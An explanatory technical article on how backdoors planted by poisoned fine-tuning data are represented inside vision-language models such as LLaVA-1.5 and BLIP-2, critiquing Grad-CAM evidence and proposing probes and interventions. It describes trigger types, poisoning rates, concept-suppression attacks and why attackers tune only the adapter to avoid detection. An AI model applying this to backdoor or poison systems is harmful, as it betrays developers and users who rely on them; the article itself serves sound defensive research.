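# How backdoors are represented inside multimodal models: overwritten features or redirected attention

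## How an image reaches the language model, and what poisoning could change

A vision-language model is a neural network that takes an image and some text and writes text in reply, such as a caption or an answer to a question about a photograph. Developers usually build one from two existing networks, one for images and one for language, and train a comparatively small part to join them. They then fine-tune the combined model on examples of their task. Those examples often come from the web or from outside labelling firms, and anyone who can slip altered examples among them can plant a backdoor. A backdoor is behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular feature, called the trigger. The model then gives an output that the attacker chose, such as a refusal or a fixed sentence, but otherwise answers normally.

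Measuring whether a backdoor works is much easier than working out what it changed inside the model. Poisoned training may have replaced the internal features that represent the image, left them intact but changed how much weight the model gives to each, or added something alongside them. A defence that corrects the weighting can only help if the original features survive. Some of the evidence about what changed comes from heat-map methods such as Grad-CAM, which colours image regions by how strongly a chosen output depends on them. Judging that evidence requires knowing the route an image takes through the model, because each component along it allows some changes and rules out others.

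### From pixels to visual tokens

Much of the research on these backdoors uses LLaVA, a family of open models. *Visual Instruction Tuning* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2023) introduced the original LLaVA, which joins an image network called CLIP to a language model called Vicuna. Later that year, *Improved Baselines with Visual Instruction Tuning* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2023) revised it into LLaVA-1.5.

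An image enters LLaVA-1.5 at 336 by 336 pixels. The vision encoder, a version of CLIP, divides it into a 24-by-24 grid of patches, each 14 by 14 pixels. *Imp* (2024), a paper on multimodal models for phones, describes the output as a sequence of 576 feature vectors, one for each patch. *OnceSelect* (2026), which studies how to choose fine-tuning data, takes these vectors from the encoder's second-to-last layer and gives their length as 1,024 numbers. The encoder's 24 layers mix information between patches, so each patch's vector also contains information from other patches. A coloured square in one corner of the image can therefore affect the vectors for other corners.

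These vectors are in the wrong format for the language model, so a small network translates them. This is the adapter, which many papers call the projector or connector. In the first LLaVA it was a single matrix. LLaVA-1.5 uses a multilayer perceptron (MLP) with two layers, which *ProjLens* (2026), a study of what backdoors do to this component, writes as

$$f(x) = W_2\,\mathrm{GELU}(W_1 x + b_1) + b_2$$

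Here $x$ is one feature vector, $W_1$ and $W_2$ are trained matrices, and $b_1$ and $b_2$ are trained offsets. GELU is a smooth function that leaves large positive numbers almost unchanged and moves negative ones towards zero. In the version with 7 billion parameters, the adapter turns each vector of 1,024 numbers into one of 4,096, the same length as the language model's word vectors. *X-LLaVA* (2024) describes a LLaVA-1.5 set-up in which each output vector has 5,120 numbers. The number of vectors stays at 576 in both cases, and each output vector is called a visual token.

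The language model receives the visual tokens and the vectors for the question's words as one sequence, and it writes its answer one token at a time. A visual token has the same shape as a word vector and passes through the same layers, though it need not resemble the vector of any word. Vicuna-7B has 32 layers, according to *From One-to-One to Many-to-Many* (2026), which tests other ways of feeding image features into the language model.

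Which parts a developer trains decides where a backdoor can sit. For the original LLaVA, Liu and colleagues first trained only the projection matrix, on 595,000 image-caption pairs, and then trained the projection and the whole language model together. They kept the vision encoder frozen throughout, meaning that its weights never changed. People who adapt a released model to a new task often train even less. Some tune the adapter alone. Others use LoRA (low-rank adaptation), which leaves a large weight matrix $W$ as it is and trains two thin matrices $B$ and $A$ whose scaled product the model adds to it:

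$$W' = W + c\,BA$$

The rank $r$ is the width of the thin matrices, and $c$ is a fixed scaling factor. With the rank of 128 that *OnceSelect* uses, a matrix of 4,096 by 4,096 entries gets by with about 1 million trained numbers instead of 16.8 million. *OnceSelect* inserts LoRA into every linear transformation of the language model's layers, including those that compute attention. (Papers often call these thin matrices "adapters" as well, which invites confusion with the network between encoder and language model.)

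### Adapters with and without attention

The MLP adapter processes each visual token separately, so one token cannot influence another. It has the same form as the feed-forward step in a transformer, the architecture used by both the vision encoder and the language model. *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) describes that step as "applied to each position separately and identically". A poisoned MLP adapter can change a token's content and the length of its vector, but it cannot move content from the trigger's position to another or give a token less weight because a trigger appears elsewhere in the image. Any information about the trigger in a distant visual token must therefore come from the frozen encoder.

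BLIP-2 (Li, Li and colleagues, 2023), an earlier model, connects a frozen encoder to a frozen language model through an attention-based adapter, a small transformer called the Q-Former. The Q-Former holds 32 trained query vectors of 768 numbers each. These queries exchange information among themselves and, in every second block, gather information from the image features by cross-attention (attention from one set of vectors to another). A linear layer then converts the 32 resulting vectors to the language model's width, and they go in front of the text. *From Pixels to Prompts* (2026), an overview of the field, treats this design of two frozen backbones and a trainable bridge as a template.

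The Q-Former outputs 32 by 768 numbers, less than a tenth of the 257 by 1,024 that a CLIP-type encoder produces at the resolution Li and colleagues use. They describe this reduction as a bottleneck that forces selection. LLaVA-1.5's adapter widens each vector and drops none. The Q-Former has 188 million parameters, while LLaVA-1.5's adapter at the 7B size has about 21 million, calculated from the dimensions above.

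Each Q-Former token gathers information from the whole image, so attention to it cannot simply be mapped onto a single patch. A Q-Former also has its own query and key matrices, so poisoning could redirect attention inside the adapter, which is impossible in LLaVA's adapter. In *Test-Time Attention Purification for Backdoored Large Vision Language Models*, Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026) planted working backdoors in both LLaVA-1.5 and InstructBLIP, a successor to BLIP-2 with a Q-Former. Both designs are therefore vulnerable, but an explanation of how backdoors work in one may not hold for the other.

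### Poisoned data, triggers and success rates

An attacker who poisons fine-tuning data takes some ordinary examples, each made of an image, a question and an answer, adds the trigger to the image and changes the answer. Training on the mixture aims at a model $f$ that satisfies two conditions at once:

$$f(x, q) = o \qquad\text{and}\qquad f(x \oplus \Theta,\, q) = o^{*}$$

Here $x$ is an image, $q$ a question and $o$ the normal answer; $x \oplus \Theta$ is the image with the trigger, and $o^{*}$ is the output the attacker wants.

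The poisoning rate measures how much of the data the attacker altered, but papers compute it differently. *ProjLens* divides the number of poisoned examples by the number of clean ones and uses a rate of 10%, so about one training example in eleven is poisoned. Zhang and colleagues poison 1,500 of 3,000 examples and call this a rate of 0.5, which would be 100% by the *ProjLens* definition. This difference matters when comparing the internal changes in the two studies, because a model trained with the trigger in half of its examples may well learn it differently from one trained with it in one in eleven.

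The usual measure of an attack is the attack success rate (ASR), the share of triggered inputs that produce the attacker's output. ASR measures only outputs, so two models with an ASR of 100% can produce that output through quite different internal mechanisms.

Triggers come in several forms, and the form determines which analysis tools can give useful results. A patch trigger is a small local mark, such as a coloured square or an icon, so a researcher can check whether a heat map lights up at its position. A global trigger changes the whole image, for example by adding faint noise to every pixel, blending in a second picture, warping the image slightly, or converting it to the style of an oil painting. This leaves no specific region of the heat map to check. A concept trigger is something that occurs naturally in photographs, such as a dog. It has a location in each image, but the model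 already has features for dogs and needs them for normal answers too, so one would also expect a bright spot on the dog in a model without a backdoor.

### Weights and values in attention

Inside the language model, tokens influence one another only through attention. Each layer has several attention heads that work in parallel. In each head, every token vector $t$ yields three shorter vectors by multiplication with three trained matrices: a query $q = tW_Q$, a key $k = tW_K$ and a value $v = tW_V$. The attention weight with which token $i$ draws on token $j$ is

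$$a_{ij} = \frac{\exp(q_i \cdot k_j / \sqrt{d_k})}{\sum_m \exp(q_i \cdot k_m / \sqrt{d_k})}$$

where $d_k$ is the length of the query and key vectors. The division by the sum makes the weights for each token $i$ add up to 1. The head's output for token $i$ is then a weighted sum of value vectors:

$$z_i = \sum_j a_{ij}\, v_j$$

Vaswani and colleagues give the same computation in matrix form as $\mathrm{softmax}(QK^T/\sqrt{d_k})\,V$. The layer merges the results of all heads and adds them to token $i$'s existing vector. In a language model that writes from left to right, a mask sets the weight on later tokens to zero, so when a question follows the image, its words can draw on the visual tokens but not vice versa.

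Queries and keys determine the weight each token gets in the attention output, and values determine the content it contributes. An attention map shows only the weights.

### Overwriting, redirecting and additive shift

The candidate explanations differ over what poisoning changes. Under overwriting, poisoning replaces the features a component carried before, so a visual token that used to hold information about a bicycle now holds something that leads to the attacker's sentence instead. Under redirecting, the bicycle's features remain intact, but the model pays little attention to them once a trigger is present. Under additive shift, poisoning adds a direction to the existing features without removing them. *ProjLens* proposes a version of this in which the poisoned adapter learns one shared vector that pushes visual tokens towards the attacker's output.

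Each explanation makes predictions that an experiment could contradict. The baseline for clean accuracy is a clean fine-tuned control, which is the same model tuned in the same way on unpoisoned data. A probe is a small classifier that researchers train on internal vectors to test whether some piece of information is recoverable from them. In an intervention, researchers change an internal quantity and check whether the output changes.

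| | Clean accuracy | Probes | Interventions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overwriting | Below the control if the content is gone for all images; level with it if the loss occurs only on triggered ones | A probe for the original content fails on the affected features | Restoring normal attention weights does not help; restoring the old features does |
| Redirecting | Level with the control | A probe for the original content succeeds on the visual tokens | Restoring normal attention weights brings the normal answer back |
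| Additive shift | Level with the control, or slightly below | A probe for the original content succeeds; the change has a similar direction in many images | Subtracting the direction stops the backdoor; adding it to an untriggered image sets the backdoor off |

Clean accuracy is the weakest of these tests, because an effective backdoor leaves normal answers intact whatever its mechanism. The available results also tend to lack the right comparison, which is a model fine-tuned on clean data. In one of the *ProjLens* experiments, accuracy on clean questions rose from 57.92% to 66.67% after poisoned tuning, but the baseline was the model before any tuning on the task. Ordinary tuning would also have raised the score, perhaps by more, so the gain could hide a loss that only a comparison with the clean fine-tuned model would reveal.

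*ProjLens* trains a probe to distinguish triggered from untriggered images by the average of their visual tokens. Success shows that the trigger leaves a recognisable trace, but all three explanations require such a trace, so the result doesn't favour any of them. It would be more informative to probe triggered images for their original content, such as the objects in the picture. Even then, success would show only that the information is present, not whether the model uses it.

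### Two tokens, one output

A small calculation shows why outputs alone cannot settle the matter. Suppose an attention head draws on just two visual tokens. One stands for the content of the image and has the value vector (1, 0). The other stands for the trigger and has the value vector (0, 1). In the normal state the head gives the content token a weight of 0.9 and the trigger token 0.1:

$$0.9\,(1, 0) + 0.1\,(0, 1) = (0.9,\ 0.1)$$

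Now let poisoning redirect the attention and leave both value vectors alone. The weights become 0.1 and 0.9:

$$0.1\,(1, 0) + 0.9\,(0, 1) = (0.1,\ 0.9)$$

Alternatively, let the weights stay at 0.9 and 0.1 and let poisoning overwrite the content token's value with (1/9, 8/9):

$$0.9\,(1/9,\ 8/9) + 0.1\,(0, 1) = (0.1,\ 0.8 + 0.1) = (0.1,\ 0.9)$$

The head passes on the same vector in both cases. If the rest of the computation is also the same, every later layer produces the same output and the attack success rate (ASR) is unchanged. The attention map would change dramatically in the redirected case but not in the overwritten one.

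Researchers can tell redirecting from overwriting by looking inside the model. A probe on the content token still recovers (1, 0) after redirecting, but recovers (1/9, 8/9) after overwriting. If a researcher forces the attention weights back to 0.9 and 0.1, the redirected head returns to its normal output of (0.9, 0.1), while the overwritten head stays at (0.1, 0.9) because its weights never changed.

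In the same example, an additive shift could keep the normal attention weights and add (0, 8/9) to the content token, changing its value to (1, 8/9). The head's output is then (0.9, 0.9). The second number rises as much as before, without any drop in the first. If the attacker's sentence depends only on the second number, the backdoor fires with the image content still in place.

With a single image, though, the distinction between "adding" and "replacing" is partly a matter of description, because the overwritten value (1/9, 8/9) is also the old value plus (−8/9, 8/9). Telling the two apart requires more than one image. If another image's content token has the value (0.5, 0), overwriting changes both images' values to (1/9, 8/9) and erases the difference between them, whereas the additive shift changes them to (1, 8/9) and (0.5, 8/9) and preserves it.

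### Why the explanations overlap when only the adapter changes

In the example, poisoning can change weights and values independently, but this isn't possible in the set-up of many experiments. *ProjLens* and most of the experiments of Zhang and colleagues tune only the adapter, which is enough to plant a backdoor. Zhang and colleagues suggest that an attacker would leave the encoder and language model unchanged because, for a public model, a defender can compare them with the official files and notice any change.

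A frozen encoder produces the same feature vectors for a given image before and after poisoning, so overwriting can only begin at the adapter. The encoder also cannot learn to respond more strongly to the trigger, so the adapter can only use whatever trace the trigger already leaves in those vectors.

A frozen language model has a less obvious consequence. Its matrices $W_Q$, $W_K$ and $W_V$ keep their old entries, so its attention weights are a fixed function of the tokens it receives. The words of the question enter with the same vectors as before. Poisoning can therefore move the language model's attention only by changing the visual tokens. Suppose the poisoned adapter changes visual token $j$ from $t_j$ to $t_j + \delta_j$. In the first layer, if one leaves aside the normalisation of vectors and the encoding of positions, this changes the score behind the attention weight from word $i$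 by

$$\Delta s_{ij} = \frac{(t_i W_Q)\cdot(\delta_j W_K)}{\sqrt{d_k}}$$

and changes the value that the token contributes by

$$\Delta v_j = \delta_j W_V$$

The same $\delta_j$ appears in both lines. In the two-token example, changing the attention weights from (0.9, 0.1) to (0.1, 0.9) requires the trigger token's score to rise by 2 ln 9, or about 4.4, relative to the content token's. When only the adapter is trainable, some $\delta$ has to produce that rise, and it will usually change values too. A single head's value stays the same if $\delta_j W_V$ is zero for that head, but this can hardly be true of all heads at once. In the layout of Vaswani and colleagues, the heads divide the model's full width among them, so their value matrices side by side form a square matrix. Unless that matrix is singular, every non-zero $\delta_j$ changes the value in at least one head.

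The same change can therefore be described in two ways. It is an additive shift at the adapter's output, or an overwriting if the old content does not survive, and a redirection of attention at a later attention head. These descriptions compete only when they refer to the same place in the model, so a paper that reports altered attention does not refute one that reports altered features. From the second layer on, the two are even harder to separate, because the representations of the question's words have already absorbed altered values and produce altered queries.

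It is still unclear which part of $\delta$ produces the attacker's output, the part that changes the attention weights through the keys or the part that acts through the values. To separate the two, a researcher can run the poisoned model with its attention weights fixed at those of an unpoisoned model while keeping the poisoned values, or keep the poisoned weights and substitute the unpoisoned values, and see which version still produces the attacker's sentence.

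When LoRA's low-rank matrices modify $W_Q$ and $W_K$, as in *OnceSelect*, poisoning can redirect attention without changing the visual tokens. A change in attention in the LoRA version of LLaVA-1.5 that Zhang and colleagues backdoored therefore does not imply a change in the features that the adapter delivers.

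## Grad-CAM on a poisoned adapter: the claim that backdoors use spare capacity

An adapter may have capacity that ordinary tasks don't use, and a backdoor that occupied only that capacity could leave the features behind normal answers unchanged. Shen, Lyu and colleagues (2025), in *Concept-Guided Backdoor Attack on Vision Language Models*, report evidence for this in LLaVA-1.5. They used Grad-CAM to draw heat maps for individual visual tokens before and after poisoning, with a dog as the trigger. Some tokens that had shown no response to the dog responded strongly after poisoning. They inferred that the backdoor uses "unused capacity rather than simply overwriting existing representations". This inference depends on what Grad-CAM measures.

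### How Grad-CAM computes a heat map

Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016) designed Grad-CAM for convolutional networks, whose layers each output a stack of small grids. Each grid, called a channel or feature map, records how strongly one learned feature appears at each position in the image. Grad-CAM also needs a single number that the network computes later, such as its score for "dog" before the scores become probabilities.

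Call that number $y$, and let $A^k_{ij}$ be the value of channel $k$ at row $i$ and column $j$. The first step finds how much $y$ would change if each of these values rose slightly, and averages the result over all $Z$ positions. This gives one weight per channel:

$$\alpha_k = \frac{1}{Z}\sum_i\sum_j \frac{\partial y}{\partial A^k_{ij}}$$

The second step adds up the channels with these weights and sets negative results to zero, an operation called ReLU:

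$$L = \mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\sum_k \alpha_k A^k\Big)$$

Selvaraju and colleagues use the ReLU to keep only the regions that raise the score. Without it, their maps sometimes covered more than the object. The score can be any differentiable quantity, including one for a word in a caption, so the same image and network can produce many different heat maps.

Take an image with four regions, a dog at the top left and grass along the bottom. Channel 1 responds to fur and channel 2 to grass:

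$$A^1=\begin{pmatrix}3&1\\0&0\end{pmatrix},\qquad A^2=\begin{pmatrix}0&1\\2&2\end{pmatrix}$$

Suppose the gradients of the "dog" score with respect to the two channels are

$$\begin{pmatrix}0.8&0.4\\0.4&0.4\end{pmatrix}\qquad\text{and}\qquad\begin{pmatrix}-0.1&-0.3\\-0.4&-0.2\end{pmatrix}$$

Their averages are 0.5 and −0.25, and the heat map is

$$\mathrm{ReLU}\begin{pmatrix}1.5&0.25\\-0.5&-0.5\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}1.5&0.25\\0&0\end{pmatrix}$$

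The Grad-CAM map highlights the dog and leaves the grass blank, even though the grass lowers the network's score for "dog". A blank region may have no influence on the chosen output, or it may count against it.

Now suppose poisoning leaves both channels alone and changes only how later layers use them, so that the weights become −0.25 and 0.5. The heat map moves to the bottom of the image:

$$\mathrm{ReLU}\begin{pmatrix}-0.75&0.25\\1&1\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}0&0.25\\1&1\end{pmatrix}$$

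Suppose instead that the weights stay at 0.5 and −0.25 but poisoning swaps the contents of the two channels. The calculation gives the same map. Grad-CAM multiplies features by their influence on the output, so we can't tell from a changed map whether the features or their influence changed.

### A dog as the trigger

Shen and colleagues trained a small classifier to score how strongly a photograph shows a given concept, and poisoned the 1% of training images that scored highest for "dog". They inserted the phrase "bad model with backdoor injection" in the captions of those images, without adding any mark to the images themselves. They then tuned only the adapter, keeping the vision encoder and the language model frozen.

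The training task gives some reason to expect the original features to survive. Dogs are common in Flickr8k, one of the study's three captioned-photo datasets, so a 1% cut-off leaves many dogs among the clean examples. The model still has to write ordinary captions containing the word "dog" for those. The poisoned captions also describe the picture, apart from the inserted phrase. An adapter that erased the image content would do badly on both kinds of example.

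That is an argument from the training objective. A simple check would be to delete the inserted phrase from the captions of triggered images and score the rest, but Shen and colleagues report caption quality only for untriggered images.

An earlier workshop paper, *Backdooring VLMs via Concept-Driven Triggers*, found that attack success rises and falls with the strength of the concept in the image. This suggests the backdoor draws on the model's existing concept features. It would do so whether poisoning then added a new signal to the tokens or replaced their contents.

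Shen and colleagues made the heat maps by applying Grad-CAM to the last layer of the adapter in LLaVA-1.5-7B. They show five of what they describe as 256 visual tokens and single out token 137. They call it neutral before poisoning and write that it attends strongly to the dog afterwards. They give more examples in an appendix and describe several tokens as redirected towards the dog.

### What a heat map for one token can mean

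LLaVA's adapter has no attention, so inside the adapter, token 137 cannot start attending to a dog elsewhere in the image. The heat map must show some kind of gradient-based sensitivity. Which kind depends on the score that Shen and colleagues differentiated, which they do not state.

Standard Grad-CAM would take the score from the language model's output, for example the probability of the word "dog" or of the attacker's phrase. The adapter's last layer produces a grid of visual tokens, each with 4,096 numbers, and Grad-CAM would treat these as 4,096 channels. The result would be one heat map for the whole layer, in which token 137 contributes a single cell. Drawing a separate map for each token takes an extra step, which Shen and colleagues don't describe either.

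One way to get such a map is to take the score from a single token, for instance the length of its vector, and to use the vectors entering the adapter as the feature maps. Let $x_i$ be the encoder's vector for patch $i$, and let $y_j$ be a number computed from visual token $j$ alone. Because the adapter doesn't mix positions,

$$\frac{\partial y_j}{\partial x_i}=0 \quad\text{for } i\neq j$$

Write $g_j$ for the one gradient that remains, $\partial y_j/\partial x_j$. Grad-CAM averages over all $n$ positions, which turns $g_j$ into a set of channel weights $g_j/n$, and applies those weights everywhere in the image:

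$$L_i=\mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\frac{g_j\cdot x_i}{n}\Big)$$

Patch $i$ is highlighted in the map for token $j$ if its features point in the direction to which that token is sensitive. The dog could therefore be highlighted in the map for token 137 even though the adapter carries nothing from the dog's patches to that token. The adapter also applies the same matrices at every position, so if tuning makes it more sensitive to dog features, $g_j$ will tend to turn towards them at many positions, including some that have no part in producing the attacker's phrase.

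Another possibility is to follow the gradients further back into the encoder, where attention does mix patches. The map would then show which parts of the photograph influence token 137. This reading fits the claim better, but with a frozen encoder, the poisoned adapter can only have amplified what the vector at position 137 already held about the dog. That would be quite plausible, because some large vision encoders keep information about the whole image in a few background tokens with unusually long vectors.

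Shared weights are also a problem for the idea of an unused token, because no adapter parameter is specific to position 137, so the position has no spare capacity of its own. Any spare capacity would have to be in the adapter's hidden units or in output directions that ordinary images hardly use. The idea applies more literally to BLIP-2, whose adapter has a trained query vector for each output token. Shen and colleagues also attacked BLIP-2, but their heat maps come from LLaVA.

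Shen and colleagues write of "256 continuous tokens", which is also odd because LLaVA-1.5 normally has 576. They may have run a lower-resolution variant, since an image of 224 by 224 pixels would give 16 by 16 patches, or 256. Liu and colleagues tested several versions at that resolution while developing LLaVA-1.5, including one with the two-layer adapter. The phrase could also mean a consecutive stretch of the 576 tokens.

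The difference changes where token 137 lies in the image. Counting tokens from zero, row by row, it is in the ninth row and tenth column of a 16-by-16 grid, close to the centre. In a 24-by-24 grid, it is in the sixth row and eighteenth column, towards the upper right. Photographers tend to put a dog near the middle of the picture, so in the 16-by-16 grid token 137 may often represent part of the dog, and its response would be unsurprising.

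A neutral map also doesn't show that a token was unused. The ReLU leaves a region blank when its contribution is negative, as it did with the grass. A token that is irrelevant to describing a dog can still be needed to describe the fence behind it. Showing that the token is unused would require removing it and finding that captions for a wide range of images stay the same.

The strength of the evidence also depends on how Shen and colleagues chose their five tokens, which they call "sampled" without giving a sampling rule. If ordinary fine-tuning made 2% of tokens switch from neutral to sensitive to dogs, about five of 256 tokens would switch without any backdoor, enough to fill the figure. At that rate, five tokens drawn at random would have only about a 10% chance of including even one that switched, so finding several would be much stronger evidence.

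Using a dog as the trigger makes the heat maps even harder to interpret, since even a model without a backdoor should respond to dogs. The maps would highlight the dog whether poisoning had overwritten background features with a dog signal, the adapter had added such a signal alongside the old features, or the language model now gave more weight to existing features.

### Caption quality and the missing control

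Behavioural results could support the claim in another way, since a backdoor that used only idle capacity should do little harm to normal captions. Shen and colleagues measure caption quality with several scores, among them CIDEr. It compares a caption with ones that people wrote for the same image and gives more credit for matching distinctive words than common ones. Scores can exceed 100. For LLaVA-1.5 with the dog trigger they report:

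| Training data | CIDEr, clean model | CIDEr, poisoned model | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flickr8k | 104.8 | 97.9 | 100% |
| Flickr30k | 92.9 | 83.8 | 95.8% |
| COCO | 137.8 | 118.0 | 100% |

The poisoned models lose about 7%, 10% and 14% of the clean score. On COCO, the loss is much larger than in most of the attacks with pixel-based triggers that Shen and colleagues ran for comparison. Four of those left CIDEr between 134.6 and 136.8, although a fifth lowered it to 108.3. BLIP-2 lost less with the dog trigger, falling from 144.5 to 139.9 on COCO with a success rate of 96.2%. The LLaVA figures suggest that the backdoor changed more than the model's response to the trigger.

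However, they are weak evidence of overwriting. Strength of concept is a matter of degree, so a model may also insert the attacker's phrase in captions for images just below the cut-off. Five stray words in an otherwise good caption would lower its CIDEr score even if the model had lost no visual features. Shen and colleagues measure how often the phrase appears for images above the cut-off, but they don't report how often it appears for images below it.

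The split between the two groups of images also affects the scores. As an illustration, Shen and colleagues describe a Flickr8k test set in which 30 of 1,000 images exceed the cut-off. The success rate would come from those 30 and the caption scores from the other 970. A backdoor that works 90% of the time would succeed on all 30 images in about 4% of trials, so a measured success rate of 100% would be an imprecise estimate. Because the caption scores exclude the images with the strongest dog signal, they would largely miss any loss of features that affects only those images.

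Shen and colleagues' experiment on how heavily to weight poisoned examples in training provides a rough control. They trained LLaVA on Flickr8k with four weightings. At the lowest, the attack success rate was 0%, so no backdoor formed, yet CIDEr was 93.5, lower than the 97.9 of the fully successful attack. The next two weightings gave success rates of 33% and 67%, with CIDEr scores of 62.7 and 101.6. Caption quality evidently varied a lot between runs for reasons unrelated to the backdoor's strength, and the loss of 6.9 points in the main experiment is well within that variation.

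The run without a backdoor is not a clean fine-tuned control, because its training data contained the poisoned captions. Shen and colleagues fine-tuned each model on its dataset before the poisoning. The "original" adapter in their heat maps could come from that stage or from LLaVA's developers, and they don't specify which. If it was the developers' release, the comparison combines the effects of poisoning and of learning to caption Flickr8k. The adapter from the fine-tuning stage would be a better baseline, but the poisoned adapter had more training than that one too.

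The control also has to match the weighting. In the LLaVA attack, the average loss on poisoned images counted 1,000 times as much as the average loss on clean ones, and nearly all the poisoned images presumably showed dogs. That much weight on photographs of dogs could well make the adapter more sensitive to dogs, even with normal captions. To isolate the effect of the attacker's phrase, the control should use the same photographs at the same weight, with their original captions. If token 137 also responds to the dog in this model, the change is not due to the backdoor.

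### An attack that suppresses a concept

Shen and colleagues also built an attack whose design is closer to overwriting. It is meant to stop the model from mentioning something in the image. In the main experiment, the model should describe a cat as something else, such as a dog. No caption in the training data contains the word "cat".

During training, a temporary layer translates the language model's hidden states (the vectors from which it predicts the next word) into activations for 100 named visual features, such as "whisker length" and "pointed ears". A second output predicts words from these activations, alongside the model's normal output. Shen and colleagues pick the 20 features that contribute most to the word "cat" and tune the adapter to push their activations towards zero. The training objective also keeps the two outputs similar, so that the suppression carries over to the normal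 one. The researchers discard the temporary layer after training.

An attack counts as a success when the clean model mentions a cat in an image and the attacked model does not. The success rate was 34.1% after training on Flickr8k, 70.5% on Flickr30k and 98.9% on COCO. CIDEr fell from 104.8 to 96.6 for Flickr8k, from 94.0 to 91.2 for Flickr30k and from 137.9 to 118.5 for COCO.

These rates somewhat overstate how often the concept itself disappears. Shen and colleagues had a language model sort the 174 successful attacks on the COCO model. In 126 the caption named something else, in 22 it left the cat out, and in 26 it used a synonym such as "kitten". The reported rate implies 176 test images, so the success rate without the synonyms is 84% (148 of 176).

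The damage also spread to other words. In a test of eight labels absent from the attack's training data, the suppression rate for "mouse" rose from 20% with the clean model to 80% with the attacked one. For "teddy" it rose from 52% to 97%, while "bus" and "balcony" hardly changed. Shen and colleagues attribute the pattern to the association of mice and teddies with cats. One would expect such spillover if the attack weakens features that several concepts share, but it is hard to explain if the attack uses only spare capacity.

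Even here, some information about cats remained. In the Flickr8k experiment, the temporary output omitted the word "cat" in 98.9% of cases, but the model's normal output omitted it in only 34.1%. Both outputs use the same hidden states, at least until their captions diverge, so in roughly 65% of the images those states still contained enough evidence for the normal output to produce "cat" when the temporary one did not. The attack had suppressed the chosen features but left other traces of the animal that the language model could use. Even a training objective aimed directly at removal may therefore fall short of overwriting.

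Shen and colleagues show Grad-CAM maps only for the dog trigger. Maps for the cat attack would be a useful comparison because the training for that attack is known to suppress features. If the two sets of maps looked alike, Grad-CAM could not distinguish added features from suppressed ones in this adapter.

### Testing for spare capacity by removing it

The idea that backdoors occupy spare capacity is older than vision-language models. In *Fine-Pruning*, Liu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2018) tested it directly on three backdoored networks for recognising faces, spoken digits and traffic signs. They ran clean inputs through each network, ranked the neurons in its last convolutional layer by average activation, and removed them one by one, starting with the least active.

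Removing the first neurons had no effect, because they responded to neither clean nor triggered inputs. The backdoor then failed abruptly once between 68% and 82% of the neurons were gone, while accuracy on clean inputs stayed close to its original level. If the procedure stopped once clean accuracy had dropped by more than 4%, the attack success rate fell from 99% to 0% for faces, from 77% to 13% for speech and from 98% to 35% for traffic signs. The results for faces and speech are strong evidence that those backdoors depended on neurons that normal inputs barely activate. The traffic-sign backdoor apparently relied partly on neurons that the normal task also needed.

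The same researchers then designed an attack that put the normal behaviour and the backdoor on the same neurons, and pruning no longer removed the backdoor. A backdoor can therefore use spare capacity but doesn't need to, and evidence from one model doesn't automatically apply to another.

A similar experiment would suit LLaVA's adapter, which in the 7B version has 4,096 hidden units between its two matrices. Researchers could record how much each unit varies over images without the trigger, then hold the least variable units at their average values, a few at a time. Setting them to zero would be riskier, since a unit with a constant output may still act as a fixed offset. If the backdoor sits in spare capacity, the attacker's phrase should disappear well before caption quality suffers. The clean fine-tuned control would show how much the same procedure reduces caption quality without a backdoor.

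To test the claim about tokens, one needs a measure of how much each token contributes to a given text $o$. A simple one replaces token $t_j$ with its average over many images, $\bar t_j$, and records the change in log-probability:

$$I_j(o)=\log p(o\mid t_1,\dots,t_j,\dots,t_n)-\log p(o\mid t_1,\dots,\bar t_j,\dots,t_n)$$

A recruited token would have an $I_j$ near zero for normal captions in the control model and a clearly positive one for the attacker's phrase in the poisoned model. Researchers could count such tokens among all 576 in each of several hundred images. Dogs appear in different places, so they would have to count tokens on the dog separately from tokens elsewhere. If Shen and colleagues are right, a substantial number of recruited tokens should lie away from the dog.

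Removing tokens one at a time may underestimate their role, because neighbouring patches contain overlapping information. *Don't Ask the LLM* (2026), a study of discarding visual tokens to save computation, runs LLaVA-1.5 with as few as 64 of its 576 visual tokens. Many tokens may therefore look unused until their neighbours are also removed. Removing them in groups would be safer.

The decisive test would be to replace the recruited tokens in the poisoned model with those the control adapter produces for the same image. If the recruited tokens carry the backdoor, the phrase should disappear and the rest of the caption should remain. Replacing an equal number of randomly chosen tokens, or of tokens on the dog, would show whether the effect is specific to the recruited tokens. If the phrase survived whichever small group was replaced, that would suggest a signal spread over the whole grid,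 as in the shared low-rank shift that *ProjLens* proposes.

A successful intervention would still support only half of the claim, because poisoning could use an idle token by overwriting it. A token that contributes nothing to normal captions can lose its old content without affecting the output. Ruling this out would require training a probe on the control model's tokens to recover something unrelated to dogs, such as background colour or texture, and applying it to the same tokens in the poisoned model.

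## Heat maps for patch triggers and for triggers without a location

A square of noise is a better test of a heat map than a dog, because no ordinary caption depends on it. If the square lights up in a backdoored model and stays dark in a clean one, a normal response to everyday objects can't explain the difference. Researchers can also put a number on it. Let $T$ be the set of image positions that the trigger covers, and $L_i$ the value of the heat map at position $i$. The share of the heat that falls on the trigger is

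$$S=\frac{\sum_{i\in T}L_i}{\sum_i L_i}$$

If the map has the same value everywhere, $S$ equals the trigger's share of the image area, which is below 1% for the patches discussed here. A value of 30% would therefore be a clear sign that the patch influences the output. But when a trigger changes every pixel, $T$ is the whole image and $S$ is 100% for any map. When the trigger is a conflict between the image and the question, no set $T$ of image positions exists. Three studies provide maps for these cases, but none reports a measure like $S$, and all rely on a few example images.

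### A noise square and a blended picture

*BackdoorVLM* (2025), a benchmark of backdoor attacks, compares two image triggers in LLaVA-1.5-7B. One is a 30-by-30-pixel square of random noise at a random place in each image. The other is a picture of Hello Kitty blended into the whole image at a strength of 0.2. Both make the model refuse to answer, always in the same words. The heat maps come from Grad-CAM on the vision encoder and cover two photographs.

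The heat concentrates sharply on the noise-square trigger but is more spread out with the blended-picture trigger. With both triggers, the backdoored models' maps are also more diffuse over the main objects than the clean model's.

*BackdoorVLM* takes the spread-out map as a sign that the model needs to detect only part of the blended pattern. This might explain why the blended trigger is easier to learn. At a poisoning rate of about 1%, its attack success rate was 97.3%, compared with 0% for the noise square. At about 5%, both reached at least 99%. However, a trigger that covers the whole image would probably produce a spread-out map even if the model needed all of it. A direct test would blend in only part of the pattern and measure the success rate.

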